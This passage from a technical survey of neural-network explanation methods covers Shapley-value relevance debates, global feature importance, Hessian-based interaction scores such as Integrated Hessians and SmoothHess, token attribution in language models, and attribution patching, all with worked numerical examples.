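$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

The feature that settles the output gets nothing, and the feature that makes no difference once $x_1 = 1$ gets all the credit.

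The critics define relevance logically. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when those features are fixed at their current values. A set is minimal if dropping any feature would remove the guarantee. In the tree, the only such set is $\{x_1\}$. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The proof does not show how common such functions are or how often users will encounter the problem.

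Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, argue that a feature with no role in the prediction should have no importance, whatever the method. This is their answer to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch between them refutes neither. They support their answer by proving that a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. In the tree, changing $x_1$ is enough to alter the prediction, while changing $x_2$ has no effect.

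The calculation supports the reply. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by 0.25 if nothing else is known and lowers it by 0.25 if $x_2$ is already known, so the score is zero because the two effects cancel. Janzing and colleagues defend Shapley values on similar grounds in another dispute. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, where each feature is either 1 or 2, the feature that equals 2 less often gets more credit. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable because the score explains a departure from the average output, and a value further from its average contributes more to that departure.

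This argument justifies the score but not the way people usually read it. A doctor who sees a score of zero will probably conclude that the feature can be ignored, which would be a serious mistake in the tree. The critics also keep Shapley's rule. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and replace it with one based on logical explanations. A simple function of this kind sets $v(S)$ to 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The resulting Shapley values are $(1, 0)$ for the tree and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the running example if its features can only be 0 or 1.

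The repair is hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no measure that always gives irrelevant features a score of zero can be computed efficiently in general. Unrealistic inputs are also a problem for logical relevance. A guarantee must hold for every combination of feature values, so a single combination that never occurs in practice can make a feature relevant.

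### From single predictions to global importance

All these scores concern one prediction. To describe a whole model, software commonly averages their absolute values over a dataset of $n$ inputs, giving $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |\phi_i(x^{(k)})|$ for feature $i$. Averaging the signed scores would be uninformative, because conditional Shapley values always average to zero. For every coalition $S$, the average of $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]$ over the data is the model's mean output, so adding a feature to the coalition does not change that average.

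In the running example with independent features, the score of $x_1$ is 0.125 at $(1, 1)$, 0.375 at $(1, 0)$, $-0.125$ at $(0, 1)$ and $-0.375$ at $(0, 0)$. The mean absolute score is 0.25, which doesn't show the direction of the effect or that $x_1$ matters three times as much when $x_2$ is 0. The average can also hide rare but large effects. A feature that shifts every patient's risk score by 0.1 gets the same global importance as one that shifts it by 10 for one patient in a hundred.

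A mean score measures only how much the output changes, so a large one does not show that the feature makes the model more accurate. Permutation importance measures a feature's effect on accuracy. It shuffles the feature's column in the dataset, so that each example receives another example's value, and records how much the model's error rises. If the labels in the running example equal the outputs, shuffling $x_1$ makes a quarter of the predictions wrong.

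Shuffling is a form of marginal removal and has the same weakness. If the two features were always equal, shuffling $x_1$ would still produce errors in a quarter of cases, all of them at $(1, 0)$, an input that never occurs in the original data. A model retrained without $x_1$ would lose no accuracy, since $x_2$ carries the same information. Kumar and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch's finding that permutation scores depend heavily on how a model extrapolates to such inputs.

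SAGE, a global version of SHAP, removes features in combination and measures the loss in place of the output. Its value function is

$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X_S, X'_{\bar S}), Y)\big] + \text{const},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ the true label and $X'_{\bar S}$ the replacement values. The Shapley values of this game divide the model's predictive performance among its features. It is tempting to use them to decide which features to keep, but Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley's conditions do not lead to a good selection. A feature's average contribution across all coalitions can differ greatly from what it adds to the particular set that the analyst intends to keep.

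## The input Hessian and interactions between features

A feature's effect on an output can depend on which other features are present, and a single score per feature either averages over that dependence or ignores it. At $(1, 1)$, for example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the features the same scores for the running example, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, as for the product $x_1 x_2$. Interaction methods score pairs of features, so they can distinguish the two functions.

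### What the off-diagonal entries measure

Suppose we raise two features by a small amount $h$, first together and then separately. The difference

$$f(x_1 + h, x_2 + h) - f(x_1 + h, x_2) - f(x_1, x_2 + h) + f(x_1, x_2)$$

is the effect of the joint change minus the two separate effects. Dividing it by $h^2$ and letting $h$ shrink gives the off-diagonal Hessian entry $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$. The entry is zero for any function that adds up separate contributions, such as $3x_1 + x_2^2$. A positive entry means that raising one feature increases the effect of the other, and a negative entry means that it reduces it.

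*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses a network that represents XOR to show what first-order scores miss. The network's output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The scores are zero at $(0, 0)$ because the input is the baseline. At $(1, 1)$ the output equals its baseline value, so the scores must sum to zero, and because the two features have identical roles, each score must be zero. The attributions therefore cannot distinguish an input with both features off from one in which two strong effects cancel.

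The function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ has the same four outputs as XOR, and the off-diagonal entry of its Hessian is $-2$ everywhere, which reveals the cancellation. The trained network's Hessian did not reveal it because the output had flattened out around all four inputs. When a network saturates, its second derivatives can be close to zero even though features interact, just as its gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters.

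### Replacing the ReLUs

A more basic problem is that the logits of ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their input Hessian is zero almost everywhere. In the running example, it is zero at $(1, 1)$ and at every nearby point.

Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth function that approximates it:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

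The larger $\beta$ is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. Replacing ReLU with softplus requires no retraining, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved that it changes the network's outputs and first-order attributions very little.

The replacement makes second derivatives available but does not remove saturation. The running example becomes $1 - s_\beta(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. With $\beta = 1$, the off-diagonal entry at $(1, 1)$ is $-0.197$, but the output drops from 1 to 0.69, so the smoothed network approximates the original poorly. With $\beta = 10$, the output is almost exactly 1, but the entry shrinks to $-0.0005$.

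### Integrated Hessians

To get past saturation, Janizek and colleagues collect second derivatives along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The Integrated Gradients attribution of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it and ask how much feature $j$ contributed to the importance of feature $i$. For two different features, the result is

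$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is a position along the line, like $\alpha$, and has nothing to do with the softplus setting. For a single feature, the formula has an additional first-order term:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta + (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta,$$

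with the derivatives again taken at $x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')$. Completeness carries over from Integrated Gradients. Each row of the matrix $\Gamma$ adds up to the Integrated Gradients score of that feature, and the whole matrix adds up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Janizek and colleagues call $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect of feature $i$, meaning what is left of its attribution after subtracting its interactions.

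In the running example, let $u = \alpha\beta$, so that the method evaluates the derivatives at $(u, u)$. The product of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has density $-\ln u$. As softplus sharpens, all the curvature gathers in a spike where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which the line crosses at $u = 0.5$. Writing the spike as a delta function $\delta$, which has area 1, gives

$$\Gamma_{12} = -\int_0^1 u\,(-\ln u)\,\delta(2u - 1)\,du = -\tfrac14\ln 2 \approx -0.173.$$

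For the main effects, the first derivative is 1 where $u < 0.5$ and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the probability that $u < 0.5$, which is $\frac12 + \frac12\ln 2 \approx 0.847$. Adding the second-derivative term, again $-0.173$, gives 0.673 for each main effect. Each row sums to 0.5 and the whole matrix sums to 1. Unlike the raw Hessian entry, the interaction score hardly depends on the sharpness of the softplus, and at a sharpness of 10 it is already $-0.169$.

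For the XOR function at $(1, 1)$, each main effect is 0.5 and each off-diagonal entry is $-0.5$, so the entries sum to zero but the cancellation is visible in the matrix. For the product $x_1x_2$, all four entries are 0.25. The nonzero main effects are odd, because moving either feature alone away from the baseline does not change the output. A main effect in $\Gamma$ therefore does not measure what a feature does without the others.

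### SmoothHess

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) object in *SmoothHess* that softplus smooths each unit inside the network separately, which gives little control over how much each part of the input space counts. They instead smooth the output by adding Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with covariance $\Sigma$ to the input and averaging, which gives $h(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$, and then take the Hessian of $h$. SmoothGrad is the gradient of $h$.

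SmoothGrad can average the gradients of noisy copies, but averaging their Hessians fails for a ReLU network because every one of them is zero. The information about bending lies in how the gradient changes from one region to the next. To recover it, write the smoothed gradient as $\int \nabla f(z)\,q(z - x)\,dz$, where $q$ is the density of the noise. Moving $x$ changes only $q$, whose derivative with respect to $x$ is $\Sigma^{-1}(z - x)\,q(z - x)$. Hence

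$$\nabla^2 h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Sigma^{-1}\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)^{\top}\big].$$

This is a form of Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, which Torop and colleagues extend to functions with kinks. To estimate SmoothHess, they draw noise vectors, compute an ordinary gradient at each noisy input, multiply as in the formula, and average the products. A finite sample rarely gives a symmetric matrix, so they average the result with its transpose.

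In the running example with a noise level of 0.5, only the 7.9 per cent of noisy copies that land below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ have a nonzero gradient. Only noise that lowers the sum can push a copy below the line, so noise and gradient are negatively correlated. The formula gives $-0.208$, which is minus the density of the noisy sum at 1.

### The Shapley interaction index and why the scores disagree

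Derivatives are not the only way to define an interaction. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, removes features outright. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, illustrate the idea with the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" describe a novice only in combination. For a pair of features and a coalition $S$ of other features, let

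$$\Delta(S) = v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The index averages this difference over all coalitions that contain neither feature:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i, j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 2)!}{(d - 1)!}\,\Delta(S).$$

The Shapley interaction index of two features equals the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the running example, the only coalition of other features is the empty one, so the index is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. It is negative because each feature adds 1 to the output when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present.

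We can now compare all four scores on the two functions that have the same Shapley values. The input is $(1, 1)$, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$ for methods that need one.

| Score for the pair | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Hessian entry | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, sharp softplus | $-0.173$ | 0.25 |
| SmoothHess, noise 0.5 | $-0.208$ | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | $-1$ | 1 |

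The scores disagree because they collect curvature from different places. The raw Hessian looks only at the input, where the running example is flat. SmoothHess averages the curvature around the input, giving more weight to nearby points. Integrated Hessians uses only the point where the straight line crosses the fold and multiplies the curvature there by $\alpha\beta$. It also lists the pair twice, as $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$, so the pair's full share of the output is $-0.347$. With two features, the Shapley interaction index collects all the curvature in the square between baseline and input, since

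$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2.$$

The fold runs right across this square, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and contributes $-1$.

Integrated Hessians can overlook features that matter only together if its path doesn't cross the fold in the function. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, and Integrated Hessians gives the pair a score of zero in the sharp limit. The Shapley interaction index is 1, because removing either feature brings the output to zero.

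The scores also differ in a trained network. Zhang and colleagues computed three of them for one softplus network on handwritten digits. The average strength was $5.09 \times 10^{-4}$ for the raw Hessian, $0.81 \times 10^{-4}$ for Integrated Hessians and $5.76 \times 10^{-4}$ for the Shapley interaction index. They conclude that the methods define different kinds of interaction. The algebra supports this conclusion better than the experiment does, because average strengths do not show whether the methods identify the same pairs.

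### Tests of Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues built two artificial datasets with known interactions. Each input had five independent Gaussian features, and the label was a weighted sum of ten terms, one for each pair of features. Each term was the product of the pair in one dataset and their minimum or maximum in the other. They trained a smooth network on each dataset, then measured the rank correlation between the pair scores and the true contributions for individual inputs.

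| Method | Products | Minima and maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Raw Hessian | 0.008 | $-0.086$ |

The raw Hessian's failure on products is less serious than it looks. For a term such as $10x_1x_2$, the Hessian entry is 10 at every input, while the term's true contribution changes sign with the features. Multiplying the entry by both feature values would fix this. When Janizek and colleagues averaged magnitudes over the whole dataset, all three methods ranked the pairs perfectly. The weak results on minima and maxima matter more in practice, because ReLU networks are built from kinked functions like these.

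In another test, they added noise to the highest-ranked interactions in the labels, retrained the network and recorded how quickly its error rose. The main text claims that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method, but the appendix says that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did just as well. The practical advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, they estimated that the sampled index would take 1,000 hours.

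They also looked for interactions in DistilBERT, a compact language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, while a small convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network. These interactions are consistent with the two predictions and suggest that only DistilBERT had learned how negation works, though a few chosen sentences cannot show how often the interaction scores are right.

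Saturation produced a less intuitive pattern in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", where the negative adjectives interacted positively with one another. DistilBERT already classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.8 per cent confidence, so each further adjective could add very little. The positive score means that the words are partly redundant, not that they sound favourable together. The running example also involves redundancy, but its score is negative. The score for XOR is negative too, but it reflects cancellation, so the sign alone does not show whether features are redundant or cancel each other.

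The best evidence comes from a model that Janizek and colleagues trained on 12,362 measurements to predict how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. First-order scores ranked the drug Venetoclax as the most important feature, but its effect varied between samples. Using Integrated Hessians, they traced part of this variation to a strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and external data confirmed that the two work less well together ($p = 2.31 \times 10^{-4}$). This check doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation looks, but it covers only one pair of drugs.

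### Tests of SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues asked how well SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together predict the network's output near an input. They used them as the gradient and Hessian in a second-order Taylor expansion and measured its mean squared error within a given distance of the input. Their tests covered three image datasets, two kinds of output and three distances, and SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations. The following errors are for class logits on CIFAR-10:

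| Method | Distance 0.25 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.12 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 5.0 |

The comparison favored softplus, which was tried with over a hundred settings, against three for SmoothHess. It shows convincingly that second-order terms describe the network better near an input, but not that the scores for individual pairs of features are right, because some of the improvement may come from the diagonal of the Hessian, which describes how the output curves along single features.

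Torop and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a known interaction between two features. They trained a network to reproduce $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ was 5, 3, 12 or $-10$ depending on the quadrant. At the origin, the equally weighted average of the four interactions is 2.5. SmoothHess came close to this value at every noise level except the smallest, while the softplus Hessian almost never did.

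They then applied SmoothHess to spirometry, a lung test in which a patient breathes out into a device that records volume over time. Their network predicted how much air a patient could expel in one second, using recordings that clinicians would normally reject because of coughing. For a patient who coughed early, the strongest interactions linked the first half-second to the plateaus the coughs left in the curve. For a patient without an early cough, the interactions were weaker and occurred near small later fluctuations. These are only two patients, and the interpretation rests on what seems medically reasonable. A comparison between two architectures is more informative. In a network with narrower filters, SmoothHess found interactions mainly between neighbouring times, as one would expect from the design.

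### Second-order explanations of the loss

Even a ReLU network has a nonzero input Hessian if one differentiates the loss instead of a logit, since the softmax function and the logarithm are curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived it exactly:

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top},$$

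where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits and $p$ lists the class probabilities. The rank of this matrix is at most the number of classes. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, they could therefore compute its eigenvectors in about 4.2 seconds without ever storing the full matrix.

The Hessian of the loss can show an interaction between features that don't interact in the logits. Suppose one class has the logit $x_1 + x_2$ and the other has the logit 0. The features contribute separately to the logit, but the Hessian of the loss for the first class has an off-diagonal entry of 0.105 at $x = (1, 1)$, so whether two features interact can depend on which output one explains.

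Singla and colleagues wanted to know whether the Hessian changes a saliency map. They looked for the change $\Delta$ to the input that most increases the second-order approximation of the loss, with a penalty on large changes:

$$\max_\Delta\; g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta - \lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss. Without the Hessian term, the solution is $g/(2\lambda)$, which is the ordinary gradient map up to scale. With the Hessian term, the solution is $(2\lambda I - H)^{-1}g$. They proved that when the predicted class has probability near 1 and there are many classes, $H$ has approximately rank one and its main eigenvector points along $g$. The second-order solution is then also a multiple of the gradient, so the two heat maps look the same.

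The proof assumes that the classifier spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, which real classifiers seldom do. However, the result held approximately for a standard network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The maps were nearly identical for confident predictions and differed substantially for uncertain ones. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order maps are more faithful in uncertain cases, but they judged the maps only by eye.

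They did not resolve the case of few classes. For exactly two classes, their formula gives $H = p_1p_2(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^{\top}$, and $g$ is a multiple of $w_1 - w_2$. The Hessian term therefore cannot change the map of a two-class ReLU network at any level of confidence.

Singla and colleagues also penalized the sum of the absolute values in $\Delta$ so that the map would highlight groups of related pixels. In the version without the Hessian, the penalty cannot capture dependence between pixels, because the problem splits into a separate one for each pixel. The solution shrinks the gradient's larger entries by a constant and sets the small ones to zero, which makes the map look cleaner.

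### Settings, numbers of pairs and larger groups

Integrated Hessians has the same problem as Integrated Gradients, in that its scores depend on the choice of baseline. In the running example, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.25, 0.25)$ changes the pair's score from $-0.173$ to $-0.137$. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the score is zero, as it is for any pair in which one feature equals its baseline value. When no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over the training data, as Expected Gradients does.

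SmoothHess needs no baseline, but its scores depend just as much on the noise level. At $(1, 1)$ the score is practically zero for a noise level of 0.1, $-0.208$ for 0.5, $-0.220$ for 1 and $-0.133$ for 2. With too little noise, the samples almost never reach the fold, and with too much, they spread so widely that the fold contributes less to the average. For inputs with many features, Torop and colleagues suggest a noise level of $r/\sqrt{d}$, which mostly samples points at a distance of about $r$ from the input. The user must still decide which distance is relevant.

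There are also too many scores. A colour photograph with 150,528 values has over 11 billion pairs, too many to compute routinely, let alone read, so researchers group the features. Torop and colleagues combined the spirometry measurements into half-second intervals. Zhang and colleagues divided each image into 256 cells and sampled 80 of the 32,640 possible pairs. Grouping makes the results readable but hides interactions between features in the same group.

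Pair scores also miss interactions among three or more features. At $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ gives every pair a Shapley interaction index of 0.5. So does $\frac12(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$, which has no three-way interaction. Janizek and colleagues note that one could apply Integrated Gradients to itself more than twice, but they did not try it. They suggest that some of the puzzling word pairs in DistilBERT may reflect interactions among larger groups of words.

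Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested pair scores on artificial data whose labels follow from AND, OR and XOR rules. They added irrelevant inputs, which a good method should score below every input needed for the answer. Four of their methods produce pair scores: attention weights, two variants of LRP, and SHAP-IQ, which approximates Shapley interactions. None uses the Hessian. Among networks with perfect accuracy, these methods ranked at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in 35 to 52 per cent of cases, averaged over the classes. But Schwenke and Atzmueller first took the maximum of each input's pair scores, which discards the information about which features interact.

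Another of their tests kept the scores for pairs of inputs. They averaged the scores for each combination of input values, used the averages as weights in a simple classifier and counted how often it agreed with the network. With attention, agreement rose from 60.0 per cent for single inputs to 76.5 per cent for pairs, and with SHAP-IQ it rose from 52.9 to 60.5 per cent. But it also rose from 67.0 to 74.6 per cent with Grad-CAM, which gives only one score per input, so they had copied its scores into the table of pairs. Much of the gain may therefore come from letting the classifier look up pairs of values, whatever scores it uses.

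XOR remained difficult throughout, and Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that a simple explanation of an XOR rule with $n$ inputs needs scores for groups of $n$ inputs. With 500 features, there are 124,750 pairs but more than 20 million groups of three.

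## Attribution to tokens and internal components of language models

The methods described so far explain a single output, such as the logit of one class. A language model writes an answer as a series of outputs, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers attribute these outputs either to the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) or to components inside the network.

### From a logit to a score for each token

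At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit and uses the resulting probabilities to choose the next token. Each step is therefore a classification, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, and any attribution method for classifiers can explain it. The natural quantity to differentiate is the logit of the chosen token. The difference between two tokens' logits is better for explaining why the model wrote one and not the other, such as "Spain" and not "China".

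Words are discrete, so the gradient is taken with respect to their embeddings. For token $i$ with embedding $e_i$, backpropagation returns a vector $g_i$ of the same dimension, which is commonly reduced to a single score in one of two ways. The norm $\lVert g_i \rVert$ measures sensitivity and is never negative. The dot product $e_i^{\top} g_i$ is gradient times input, summed over the embedding dimensions, and can be positive or negative. For the embedding $(2, -1)$ and the gradient $(0.5, 1)$, the norm is 1.12 but the dot product is 0, so a token can look important under one rule and irrelevant under the other. Integrated Gradients also sums its attributions over the embedding dimensions.

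Grad-ELLM, a method from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, uses attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions in the text. In each layer, the position that predicts the next token adds up vectors $v_i$ from earlier tokens with weights $\lambda_i$. If $w$ is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that sum, token $i$ gets the score

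$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda_i\, w^{\top} v_i\big),$$

which Grad-ELLM then combines across layers. As in Grad-CAM, negative evidence disappears. Huang and Chan also replace the true attention weights with a more even version to avoid scores that pile up on a few tokens. The scores therefore describe weights that the model did not use.

### Combining scores over a generated answer

To explain a whole answer, most methods compute scores for each generated token, keep only the scores for prompt tokens, and add them up. Walker and Ewetz object that this ignores the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. Suppose a prompt contains the tokens $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model writes an intermediate step $y_1$ followed by an answer $y_2$. The step depends entirely on $p_1$, and the answer gets 0.8 of its score from $y_1$ and 0.2 from $p_2$. Keeping only the direct prompt scores for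 $y_2$ gives $p_1$ a score of 0 and $p_2$ a score of 0.2, even though $p_1$ accounts for 0.8 of the answer's score through $y_1$.

Their method, CAGE, keeps all the scores in a graph whose edges run from earlier tokens to later ones. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these direct influences, the total influences are

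$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where each power adds paths that are one step longer. In the example, $p_1$ now gets 0.8 and $p_2$ gets 0.2. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE improved faithfulness scores by up to 40 per cent on average.

CAGE requires non-negative scores because scores with mixed signs can grow or cancel as they pass along the graph. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice by noting that Guided Backpropagation and LRP also suppress negative signals. This is a weak defence, because dropping negative terms is what made Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule insensitive to the chosen class. The rescaling also makes the scores for a closing bracket total one, even if the model would have written the bracket after almost any prompt.

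Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid combining steps by scoring the response $r$ as a whole. For the prompt token at position $\mu$ they compute

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(r \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(r \mid \text{prompt with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}.$$

The denominator averages the response's probability over every token that could stand at that position, weighting each token by its probability given the rest of the prompt. If the response has probability 0.3 with the actual token and 0.03 on average, the score is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score includes the prompt token's effect on every intermediate step.

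This is conditional removal applied to text, and it has the same drawback. When the surrounding words make a token almost certain, as "New" and "City" do for "York", the average barely differs from the original, so the token scores close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

### Scores that keep more of the prompt

Huang and Chan found a flaw in two popular tests of token attributions, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. Soft-NS treats each token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. It sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero and measures the distance $D$ between the model's new and original output probabilities. With $D_0$ as the distance when every embedding is zero, the result is

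$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D)}{D_0}.$$

A high value should mean that the kept tokens were sufficient for the prediction. But a method that gives every token a larger score keeps more of the prompt, and a model's output is usually closer to the original when it receives more of the prompt.

On film reviews with a Llama model, the effect was large enough to make random scores look good:

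| Method | Soft-NS | Words kept on average |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 20 |
| Raw attention | 0.052 | 17 |

To fix this, Huang and Chan make every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens. They raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the mean score is $\pi$. This changes how the scores are spread but preserves the ranking of the tokens. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

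With this correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS over five datasets on both models tested. The attribution methods differed little, and none was clearly best. On one model they averaged 0.459 to 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the tokens remained. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods misrank the top tokens or the model needs more context to do the task.

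Soft-NC removes high-scoring tokens instead of keeping them, so a larger change in the output is better. Even in the corrected results, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on one of them its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values were several times larger than elsewhere. On that model's other four datasets combined, raw attention, DeepLIFT and a method that zeroes token representations all did better. Equalising the number of kept tokens removes one unfair advantage, but the ranking still depends on how one averages across datasets, and zeroed embeddings are still unlike any text the model was trained on.

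### Attribution patching

Activation patching looks for the internal components behind a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on an original prompt, such as one asking for Barcelona's country, and on an altered prompt that asks about Beijing. The researcher then reruns the original prompt while replacing one component's activation with its value from the altered one. If $M$ is the logit of "Spain" minus that of "China", $a$ the original activation and $a'$ the altered one, the component's effect is

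$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

Activation patching is an ablation with a realistic replacement, but each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the first-order Taylor expansion at the original activation:

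$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)^{\top}\,\nabla_a M(a).$$

The estimate fails when the activation is on a flat part of a nonlinear function. In the running example, $f = 1 - \max(0, z)$, the hidden unit receives $z = -1$ on the original input $(1, 1)$ and $z = 1$ on the altered input $(0, 0)$. Patching $z$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is $-1$. But the gradient at $z = -1$ is zero, so the estimate is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

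Patching the unit's output, $h = \max(0, z)$, instead avoids this failure. The output rises from 0 to 1 and the gradient with respect to it is $-1$, so the estimate is exactly $-1$. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the nonlinearity for this reason.

Attention saturates too. A head that attends to two tokens gives the first a weight of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first token's attention score minus the second's. Suppose $M$ is this weight and patching changes $z$ from 6 to $-2$. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a true effect of $-0.878$. The gradient at $z = 6$ is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates an effect of $-0.020$.

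### Corrections to the estimate

Kramár and colleagues call their improved method AtP\*. Its first change is to recompute the attention weights exactly after a patch to a query or key, and to use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Queries and keys are the vectors whose dot products determine the attention scores. In the example, this gives the right answer, $-0.878$, because everything after the attention weight is linear.

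The second change deals with cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as $-0.99$, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component drops far down the ranking. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, and averages the absolute estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. It raised the estimates for several badly underestimated neurons in Pythia-12B, but helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

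They care most about such missed components because users can check the highest-ranked components by patching them exactly, which exposes those ranked too high but not those ranked too low. In their tests on Pythia models, even plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other approximations they tried.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error to the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation,

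$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

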